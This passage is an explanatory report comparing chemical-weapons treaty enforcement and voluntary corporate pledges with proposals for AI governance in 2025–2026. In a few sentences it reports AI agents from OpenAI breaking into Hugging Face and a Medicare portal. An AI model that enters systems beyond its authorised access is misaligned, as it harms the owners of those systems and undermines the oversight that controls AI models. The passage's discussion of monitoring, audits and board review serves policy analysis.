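The 2021 decision required Syria to fully declare its weapons and facilities before regaining its rights, according to the Oman Observer. In November 2025 the Conference relaxed this condition by letting the Council decide in light of "any progress made", and added that the decision set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal from Qatar and 66 other countries, according to Abdulghany's *The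 Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*.

At that point, 19 of the 26 problems were still unresolved. Relaxing the condition was reasonable because the new government was opening sites its predecessor had hidden. But Syria began to comply because its government fell, and there is little sign that five years without a vote contributed to the change.

### Russia: poisonings, tear gas and a lost seat

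In March 2018, attackers put a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury. He and his daughter survived, but a local woman later died after handling the discarded poison. Britain invited OPCW experts, who confirmed which chemical it was but did not say who had made or used it. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

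In 2020 a similar agent nearly killed Alexei Navalny. The following year, forty-five governments used the Convention's consultation procedure to ask Russia for an explanation, and Russia replied with questions of its own. The parties had agreed on one response to these agents in 2019, after the Salisbury attack, when they added Novichoks to Schedule 1 by consensus, with Russia's support.

In Ukraine, the best-documented accusations concern CS, a tear gas that police may use but armies may not use as a weapon. In May 2024 the OPCW considered Russia's and Ukraine's accusations against each other "insufficiently substantiated", according to The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*. That November the OPCW reported that two laboratories had found CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench, but it did not name the attacker.

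In November 2026 Ukraine gave the other parties interim results from its own investigation of that incident, which the OPCW was supporting with technical help. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) described a video from a pro-Russian channel that, according to the investigators, shows a drone dropping the grenade. Ukraine also traced grenades of this type from a Russian state factory to an arsenal and on to units at the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results* (2026).

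Ukraine claims to have recorded more than 14,000 similar cases, but these results cover only one. Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine* reported that the United States and Britain also accuse Russia of using chloropicrin, a more dangerous choking agent.

Russia denies all this. It calls Ukraine's information "not trustworthy" and accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals itself, according to Anews' *Germany accuses Russia of using prohibited chemicals against Ukraine* (2026). The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reported that in November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the European Union asked the OPCW to use its own procedures to identify those responsible. The 2018 decision appears to allow this if Ukraine requests it. Neutral governments would give an OPCW finding more weight than one from a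 country at war with Russia, but Russia could still veto any Security Council response.

Russia also lost influence in 2023, when it received 65 of the 66 votes it needed to keep the Executive Council seat it had held since the OPCW began. It has failed to regain a seat every year since. On 24 November 2026 it received 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Ukraine's foreign minister argued that a country violating the Convention could not oversee it. Losing the seat is not a formal penalty, and Russia still votes in the Conference.

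Russia's ambassador complained that countries with shared military commitments now held more than a third of the Council's seats (TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*). Fourteen of the 41 members can block a decision, because the remaining 27 fall short of two-thirds. His deputy accused EU and NATO countries of interfering in the regions' choice of candidates. The deputy's complaint has some basis in the treaty, which lets each region designate its own Council members and reserves one of Eastern Europe's five seats, "as a rule", for the country with the region's most significant chemical industry.

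### Whether a majority should decide

Supporters of the 2018 decision argued that confirming a sarin attack was of little use if inspectors were not allowed to say who was responsible, because the attacker could deny everything and try again. Britain's ambassador welcomed the OPCW's new ability to say "not just... when chemical weapons are used but by whom", according to AOL's *Chemical weapons watchdog given extra powers after UK pressure* (2018).

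India made the most careful objection. It said that perpetrators should be held accountable but voted against the decision. In *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK* (Indian Embassy in the Netherlands, 2018), India argued that the new power would make the investigator a judge as well and give the Director-General unchecked authority, and that so large a change required an amendment to the treaty. A single vote against can defeat an amendment, so Syria could have used that procedure to stop the OPCW from investigating it.

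As India said, the Convention does not expressly give the staff this task, but it does let the Conference decide "any questions, matters or issues" within the Convention's scope and vote when consensus fails. The investigators also cannot punish anyone. Governments still make that decision, and Syria lost its rights only after they held separate votes in the Council and the Conference.

China's objection is broader. One of its senior diplomats complained in 2025 that politicisation and frequent votes were undermining the OPCW's tradition of consensus (China Daily (2025)). Votes have become more common, but consensus gives every country a veto, including a country under investigation. Consensus was also easier to maintain before investigators accused a member of gassing civilians.

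The countries in the middle matter most for the OPCW's legitimacy. The American think tank FDD (2021), which wants the United States to win more OPCW votes, found in voting records that 27 countries usually sided with Russia and 38 often abstained. More countries abstained on the 2023 measures against Syria than on its suspension in 2021. Many governments evidently want neither to defend chemical attacks nor to join what they see as a Western campaign.

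Two former OPCW inspectors challenged the organisation's finding that chlorine had probably been used in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, and Russia cited them as proof of manipulation. An inquiry for the OPCW concluded in 2020 that the two had played minor roles and had not seen evidence gathered later. In 2023 the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town, killing 43 people. The later investigation was much more thorough, but the OPCW's reluctance to debate the inspectors' objections openly made it easier for Russia to dismiss the result.

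### The removal of José Bustani

The United States, like Russia, has put pressure on the OPCW. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was its first Director-General. Its members reappointed him unanimously in 2000, but early in 2002 the United States demanded that he leave.

American officials accused Bustani of mismanaging money and acting without governments' approval. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to persuade Iraq to join the Convention. Joining would have brought OPCW inspectors into Iraq and could have weakened the American case for war. The United States, which paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget, also threatened to withhold its contribution.

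A motion of no confidence in Bustani failed in the Council, where abstentions count against a proposal. The United States then took the matter to a special session of the Conference, where abstentions are not counted. On 22 April 2002 the Conference removed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Fewer than half of the governments taking part supported his removal, but the motion easily reached the required two-thirds majority. Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018) describes the next special session requested by a member, at which Britain won the attribution vote under the same rule.

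In 2003 the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies, ruled that the dismissal was unlawful. It awarded Bustani compensation, but he did not get his job back. The Convention forbids governments to influence OPCW staff in their duties, but that had not protected him from a country whose money the organisation needed.

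Governments still have leverage over the OPCW through its funding. Sputnik's *Russia to Withhold Part of Contribution to OPCW That Funds US-Imposed Team* (2023) reported that Russia and several partners withhold the part of their contributions that would pay for the Investigation and Identification Team, which Russia calls illegitimate. The United States has done more damage to the budget. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* reported that, as of October 2026, it had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution for the year. The Director-General announced a pause in operations for December that may include deployments to Syria, where inspectors now have the access they lacked for a decade.

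### What investigations achieved without the Security Council

Syria and Russia denied the attacks for years, but OPCW investigators created a lasting public record of the dates, the chemicals used and the units they held responsible. The OPCW's list of gaps in Syria's declaration also gave inspectors a starting point when the new government let them in.

Governments that accept such findings can impose their own penalties. According to Censor.NET's *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, the EU created sanctions specifically for chemical weapons in 2018, which froze the assets of 25 people and six companies and barred those people from entering EU countries. The EU has since extended them until 2031. Such sanctions inconvenience officials and suppliers, but they did not stop attacks in Syria and have not stopped the reported use of tear gas in Ukraine.

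The United States also fired missiles at a Syrian air base after the Khan Shaykhun attack in 2017, and it struck three sites with Britain and France after the Douma attack in 2018. None of these governments waited for investigators to name the attacker, so the strikes are poor evidence that OPCW findings lead to enforcement.

Prosecutions take longer. The 2018 decision requires OPCW staff to preserve evidence and share it with a UN body that builds criminal cases over Syria. In 2023, French judges issued an arrest warrant for Assad over the 2013 attacks. France's highest court cancelled it in 2025 because Assad was still president at the time of the warrant, but the judges then issued a new one. By then he had fled to Russia, which gave him asylum, but the case limits where he can safely travel.

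If an AI treaty relied on the Security Council for punishment, the United States and China could veto action against themselves, which is a more basic problem than Russia using its veto to protect an ally. The treaty's own members would need the power to suspend a violator's benefits by a vote, and those benefits would have to be worth more than the voting rights Syria lost at the OPCW.

An AI treaty should also say from the beginning, before anyone is accused, whether inspectors may name a violator. The OPCW acquired that power 21 years after the Convention took effect, when governments already knew which country it would be used against, and the vote divided them. Inspectors with that power would also need evidence that connects an attack to its source. Ukraine could trace a grenade to a factory, but connecting OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face break-in required OpenAI's own records.

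## Voluntary company pledges from the UN Global Compact to the White House accord on AI

A treaty binds states, which then have to pass laws that bind companies. In a voluntary pledge, companies make promises directly to the public, without a treaty or a law. Six American technology companies made such a pledge in September 2026, when they signed an accord on AI safety with President Trump. It is too early to know whether they will keep it, but researchers have had much longer to study the UN Global Compact, which has collected voluntary promises from companies since 2000.

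### What the Global Compact asks of companies

Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, announced the Compact at the World Economic Forum in 1999 and launched it in July 2000. Its members promise to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. The principles draw on widely accepted UN documents, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but they contain no targets. One principle, for example, is that companies should support a precautionary approach to environmental problems, but it sets no limit on pollution.

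A company joins the UN Global Compact by sending a letter of commitment from its chief executive. It must then submit a report each year, called the Communication on Progress. The chief executive signs a statement of continued support, and the company fills in an online questionnaire or uploads a sustainability report. Reports for 2026 were due by 31 July, according to the Compact's *2026 Step by Step CoP Submission Guide*. The Compact labels late companies "non-communicating" and removes any that still have not reported by the end of December.

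Nobody at the UN Global Compact checks whether the reports are true. Its *Integrity Measures Policy* of March 2024 states that the Compact has neither the mandate nor the resources to monitor members' performance and "does not aspire to become a compliance based initiative". Outsiders can complain about "systematic or egregious" abuses. The Compact's office then asks the company for comments and offers to help it improve. The office delists a company only as a last resort, normally after the company has admitted the abuse or a court has found it guilty, although the office can also remove a member whose presence harms the Compact's reputation. The policy asks everyone involved to make no public statements until the matter is resolved, so an open complaint puts little public pressure on the company.

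The UN Global Compact's published membership figures differ. In its strategy for 2026–2030, the Compact claims over 23,000 companies. Its chief executive gave a figure of over 20,000 in the *2026 Annual Letter to UN Global Compact Participants from Sanda Ojiambo*. A counter on its web page *The United Nations Global Compact* stood at 21,493 in July 2026, but that count included universities, charities and other non-business members.

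Almost as many have left or been removed. The UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* page counted 20,671 in June 2026, up from 16,113 in October 2024. This total overstates how many failed to report, because it includes some that asked to leave, which the Compact's *Non-business application handbook* classes as administrative delisting. Its *Non-Communicating Participants* page listed another 4,715 in early September, about a month after the 2026 deadline. The Compact does enforce its reporting rule, but a company that files a report every year can stay a member even if it mistreats its workers or pollutes a local river.

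### Members compared with similar companies

Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tested whether joining the UN Global Compact changed how American companies behaved. "Bluewashing" is critics' term for a company using its association with the UN, whose flag is blue, to hide a poor record. The study covered 2,950 listed companies from 2000 to 2010. By the end of 2009, 42 of them had joined the Compact.

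A rating firm had scored each company every year on "strengths" and "concerns". Strengths were mostly things a company can do cheaply, such as adopting a human rights policy or starting a recycling programme, whether or not these worked. Concerns were problems that cost a lot to fix, such as hazardous waste, heavy emissions or labour abuses among suppliers. An earlier study of the environmental ratings had found that concerns correlated with actual pollution, while strengths did not.

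Companies that joined already differed from those that did not, so simply comparing the two groups would have misled. Berliner and Prakash therefore compared how much each group changed over time. If a company's concerns rose from 2 to 3 after it joined, while those of non-members rose from 1 to 1.5 over the same years, the estimated effect of membership would be 0.5. They also repeated the test on smaller groups, matching each member with five non-members of similar size and profit.

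| Comparison | Companies | Change in strengths | Change in concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rated companies | 2,950 | +1.45 | +0.71 |
| Matched by size and profit | 246 | +0.96 | +0.49 |
| Matched by size and profit within a sector | 246 | +0.89 | +0.36 |

*Changes are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely companies' scores vary in a given year.*

Members improved on measures that were cheap to meet but got worse on expensive ones. These effects shrank under stricter comparisons but did not disappear. Another method, which predicted membership from how many other companies in the same industry had joined, gave effects several times larger. Effects that large are hard to believe for a programme that requires little more than an annual report.

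The evidence that joining the Compact made companies worse is weaker than the evidence that it didn't improve them. The sample included only 42 members, all large American companies. Companies with more concerns were more likely to join, perhaps to repair their reputations, and some may have joined because they expected more bad news. Berliner and Prakash did check whether members looked worse only because raters watched them more closely, and found no sign of this for the concerns. The Compact has since tightened its reporting deadlines. A company could once go four years without reporting before it was delisted, but now has until the end of the year.

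Other researchers have found a positive effect. Patrick Bernhagen and Neil Mitchell compared members and non-members among the world's 2,000 largest companies in 2010. Members were more likely to have a human rights policy and to appear on a list of the 100 most sustainable corporations. However, the study did not correct for the kinds of company that choose to join, and a written policy is one of the easy steps that Berliner and Prakash would also expect members to take, so the two results are compatible.

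### A forum for learning

The Joint Inspection Unit, which examines organisations across the UN system, also criticised the Compact in a 2010 report. It said the Compact lacked adequate entry requirements and an effective way to monitor whether members followed the principles, and warned that this put the UN's reputation at risk.

John Ruggie, the scholar who did most to design the Compact, had already answered this kind of criticism in 2002. He wrote that critics faulted it for not being a set of binding rules with independent monitoring, which it was never meant to be. He described its core as a learning forum, where companies would share what had worked and good practices would gradually replace bad ones. Georg Kell, then the Compact's director, said in June 2010 that it was deliberately easy to join, so that companies with serious problems could take part and learn from others.

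That is a reasonable defence for a discussion group, but learning seems to help most when companies lack knowledge, and much less when the obstacle is cost. A company that does not know how to trace the cobalt in its batteries may well learn from one that does. But Berliner and Prakash measured what members did in a country with an active local network, which is supposed to spread such lessons, and the problems that were expensive to fix did not improve.

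### What auditors and delisting can change

The chemical industry started a similar programme, Responsible Care, in the 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster in India. Member companies promised to improve their safety and environmental performance. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that American members were doing little more than they would have done anyway. The programme introduced outside monitoring in 2005. According to Berliner and Prakash, Martina Vidovic and colleagues reported in 2013 that members began to pollute less than non-members after that.

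Outside audits do not always work so well. Companies also have to pass them to be certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Some studies found that certified factories polluted less or broke fewer laws, but others, including one of British sites, found no improvement. One explanation is that the auditors check whether a company has a system for managing pollution, and a company with an excellent system can still pollute heavily.

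Requiring companies to publish data can also help. Members of a voluntary US Environmental Protection Agency programme in the early 1990s cut toxic emissions more than non-members did. American law already required factories to publish those emissions, so anyone could see whether a company was keeping its pledge.

Delisting is a limited penalty, even with good auditors. Suppose membership earns a company $5 million a year in goodwill and keeping its promises costs $3 million. An honest member gains $2 million. A member that does nothing gains the full $5 million unless auditors catch and delist it, which leaves it with nothing. Keeping the promises is more profitable on average only if the chance of being caught is above 60%.

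If keeping the promises costs $6 million instead, the honest member loses $1 million, while the dishonest one loses nothing, even if auditors are certain to catch it. No audit can make keeping the promises more profitable than breaking them, because delisting takes away only what membership was worth. A seal of approval can therefore support promises that cost less than that to keep, but more expensive ones need a larger penalty.

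### What became of earlier AI pledges

AI companies have made such pledges since 2023. That July, seven of them promised the Biden administration that they would, among other things, test their models before release and protect model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined later.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke each promise into specific steps and looked for public evidence that the company had taken them. The average score was a little over half. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where 11 scored zero, though some of these may have had good security that they did not describe in public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. A year later its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a high score for disclosure is poor evidence that a company's controls work.

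At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including one from China and two from the United Arab Emirates, went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, setting thresholds for the risks it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Four more companies signed later. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 had published a framework by the end of 2025.

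Nobody had the job of deciding whether a signatory had broken its pledge. When Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, it did not publish a safety report until about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of violating the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The commitments required companies to be open about their safety work but set no deadline for such a report, so both sides could claim to be right.

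In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It removed that pledge in February 2026 and no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. This is the free-rider problem again. A company that pauses alone bears all the losses, and the public is hardly safer if a rival builds the same system a few months later. Anthropic at least changed its policy openly, but a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes a burden offers little protection when people most want it.

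### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. It will monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make chemical weapons, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
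2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports of both and see that problems are fixed.

The accord is more specific than the Global Compact and responds to the incidents of that summer. OpenAI's leaders had missed the significance of what one of their own teams noticed weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. An internal team with real authority and a board committee that reads its reports might have kept them from missing it. The accord also includes outside auditors from the start, which the Global Compact still lacks after 26 years.

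The auditors are to judge only whether the controls are "operating as intended", a phrase quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what is intended. If it plans to review 1% of its agents' activity and does so, an auditor could report that the control works, even though the other 99% goes unreviewed. ISO 14001 has the same weakness, since a factory can be certified and still be dirty.

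Common standards would help, but the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Instead, the companies promise to meet regularly to write standards and best practices themselves. The four steps don't require them to publish the auditors' findings and include no penalties. The Global Compact can at least delist a company that stops reporting.

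### Industry standards with a regulator behind them

An industry can police itself fairly strictly under the right conditions. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends teams of experts to inspect every nuclear plant, rates each one and shares the ratings with the companies' chief executives. Insurers take the ratings into account, so a bad one costs the company money. The companies had a strong common interest in safety, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

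Even so, Joseph Rees concluded in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the industry's self-regulation had worked largely because a government regulator with the power to close plants backed it. He described how the institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. Its criticism helped bring about a change of management only after the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and closed the plant in 1987.

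AI companies share some of that common interest, since a serious accident at one could bring strict rules for all. But they are direct rivals, which most nuclear companies were not. A utility in Ohio had little reason to hide its safety methods from one in Georgia, whereas OpenAI and Google may learn a lot about each other's products by frankly discussing how their models fail. A standards body run by the companies would need its own staff and strict confidentiality rules, as the OPCW does.

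### When a pledge becomes binding

The accord allows for later legislation, noting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Supporters can point to California, where this has happened in part. Since January 2026, a state law has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The duty to publish a framework closely resembles what companies had promised in Seoul. Because companies had already written frameworks, lawmakers could see that the duty was practical, and the companies that had kept their promise had little to lose from a law that also bound their competitors.

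The California law lets a developer weaken its own framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Such a law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge, because it requires companies to follow their own rules but does not specify what those rules must contain.

A pledge can also acquire some legal force without a new law. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. It used that power against companies that falsely claimed to follow Privacy Shield, a voluntary set of rules for handling Europeans' personal data. How well this would work for the accord depends on the accord's wording. The commission would find it hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", but fairly easy to prove that the company had never hired an outside auditor.

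Critics worry that pledges delay binding rules by making them seem unnecessary. The Global Compact offers some evidence for this. Greenpeace called in 2007 for internationally binding standards to replace it, and the Compact's policy still rules out becoming a system for checking compliance. Its principles were also too vague to give lawmakers much to copy. The accord's steps on auditors and board committees would be easier to write into law, especially if governments chose the auditors, set the standard they applied and required them to publish their main findings. Governments also buy AI systems, and could refuse to buy from a company that failed its audit. Losing those contracts would cost the company far more than being removed from a pledge's list of participants.

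## What governments have agreed on AI, and what they refuse

Governments began making promises about AI at about the same time as companies. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted one American and one Chinese resolution on AI, both without a vote. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these texts made anyone responsible for checking whether governments kept to them.

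Two years later, governments were more worried about AI but found it harder to agree. In November 2026 they split 79 to 57 over a UN resolution that would not have created any inspectors.

### What the existing bodies can do

The UN's Scientific Panel has the broadest support. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nominated its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates to serve three-year terms. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. Russia, China and America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and its selection process opaque.

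The Panel's mandate excludes military AI. The Panel cannot enter companies or demand their records, so its brief on the July incident depended on what others had disclosed.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and researchers. It first took place in Geneva in July 2026 and will take place again in May 2027. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*, Guterres described one of its goals as making national rules compatible. The Dialogue can discuss such rules but not adopt them.

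In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. It would help countries coordinate their development plans, rules and technical standards, and give developing countries more access to AI. The proposal did not mention inspectors or penalties.

The only binding treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries. The treaty requires parties to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it exempts national security and lets each party choose how to apply its principles to private companies. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024.

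| Body or agreement | Can it set rules? | Can it verify? | Can it enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | No | No; it reviews available evidence | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed in 2025 | It would coordinate national rules | Not proposed | Not proposed |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | No; each side decides what to share | No |
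| Council of Europe convention | Yes, broad duties for states | Only through parties' own reports | No penalty |
| EU AI Act | Yes, detailed duties for companies | Yes | Yes, including fines |

Only the EU's AI Act combines all three powers. It places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These developers must test for serious risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

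European governments therefore need a new agency's protection less than others do, and they have good reason to object if a weaker global text might undercut their law. But the Act mainly concerns models that companies offer in the EU. How far it covers internal models, such as those that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, is less clear.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, Norway and Finland launched the broadest appeal so far for a global AI body with real powers. The President of the European Commission signed it, along with leaders and ministers of 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

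The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to accept mandatory tests before they release a model and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

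The Call's wording on the institution is cautious. To "enable" verification could mean sending inspectors or publishing test methods for national authorities to use. The Call does not mention penalties. Its thresholds would concern what a model can do, which is harder to measure than training compute. If the threshold were the ability to break into a well-defended network without help, somebody would have to design the test, run it on the model and report the result before the institution knew to call a meeting. If only the developer had run the test, the institution would depend on the developer to report the result. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the Call names no thresholds, creates no agency and binds nobody.

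The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch, though not all for the same reasons. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. France had called a Security Council meeting on the subject for two days after the launch. Counting every absent country as an opponent would therefore exaggerate the resistance, but the Call still lacked the support of the United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most.

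### Opposite answers at the Security Council

On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation. France argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge that could help attackers, in chemistry and biology as well as computing. The meeting was a briefing, so the Council took no decision.

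Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said safety should come from national laws and responsible companies, and that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States was far ahead of China and would not "stifle growth".

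This position predated the Call. According to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*, Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI in almost the same words in India in February, arguing that "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control" would hold back adoption. At the vote on the Scientific Panel, the American delegation also objected that authoritarian governments might influence an international body and use it to spread their model of surveillance.

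American companies publish a good deal and employ people who speak to journalists, so a global regulator might slow them while missing a secret military project in China. That risk is more an argument for strong verification in both countries than against any shared rules. The American alternative, in which each government legislates for its own people, also does little for a country like Australia, whose parliament cannot easily supervise a test inside a company in San Francisco.

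American companies were more open to international rules than their government. At the same meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic said no single nation should dominate AI development and urged governments to work together on its risks, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. Six days later, both companies signed the voluntary White House accord, which had no international element.

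China took the opposite position and called for limits and closer cooperation on safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that opposing such measures would help some major powers preserve their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony", according to the Russian technology site CNews. China had also welcomed the Panel and the Dialogue, whose creation Ma (2025) called a significant step forward in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

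However, China's general support for oversight does not commit it to admitting inspectors to its own laboratories, nor does it mean that China supports a slowdown. Chinese diplomats present AI largely as a means of development. In Fu (2026), *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, the ambassador told a group of countries working on AI training and access that the technology had "profound significance" for the UN's development goals. A freeze on frontier training would also leave the United States in the lead, so China has a strategic reason to avoid one. The UN suits China because many member states want the same access to technology, and because a general commitment to cooperate requires little of China until somebody proposes a specific inspection.

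### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States was more willing to deal with China directly than through the UN. Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments would hold regular talks and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

If an American company's agent entered a Chinese power company's computers during a test, China might mistake this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A quick message through such a channel could prevent that. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and OpenAI was slow to report the Medicare breach to anyone. The channel would work much better if both countries required their companies to report such incidents at once.

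The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. According to the Chinese summary of the meeting, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not published its own summary when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared, and neither side announced a breakthrough.

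Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced American AI chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* found no mention of chips in the Chinese summary. The two governments promised to cooperate on AI safety but avoided, at least in public, the dispute that most affects who can build the technology. They may return to both subjects in December, when the presidents expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

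The phrase about human control is easy to agree on, and the leaders who signed the Call for Control used almost the same words as Xi. A state can sincerely endorse it and still disagree with others about whether a company may let 1,200 agents run overnight, or about who should be allowed to ask about such runs.

The midterm elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress, which could lead to stricter American laws on AI. Control of Congress would not be enough for a treaty, because Trump would have to send it to the Senate, where approval takes a two-thirds majority.

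### Two more appeals, in Paris and Bridgetown

France's own initiative, the Paris Call, followed on 9 November. Its first signatories were six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, and several research and campaigning groups. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta or xAI.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. That would let a government without its own testing laboratory compare two models, much as common reporting formats let anyone compare countries' emissions. On enforcement, the declaration refers to safety standards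 "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so authority stays with governments.

The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), in the official English version from the French president's office, says results are urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". Canada's official English version leaves out verification, which could be a simple editing error. Neither version creates a body to do the verifying.

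Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had signed, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He spoke by video to a summit in Bridgetown that the UN and Barbados had organised.

Guterres asked governments there on 23 November to develop "within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He wanted independent checks on advanced models and cross-border reports of serious incidents. He hoped to make national approaches compatible, with comparable tests and shared terms, rather than have one set of rules everywhere (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*,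 2026).

A year is very short for a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate and over four more years to enter into force. A year might be enough for a voluntary framework, and the summit had aimed only for common principles. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* described the result as a political appeal without firm funding, and found no evidence that the United States or China had promised to support it. Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December, so his successor would have to do most of the work.

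### What the vote of 25 November was about

Two days after the Bridgetown summit, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, voted on an AI resolution proposed by Russia with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The full General Assembly was due to consider it in December.

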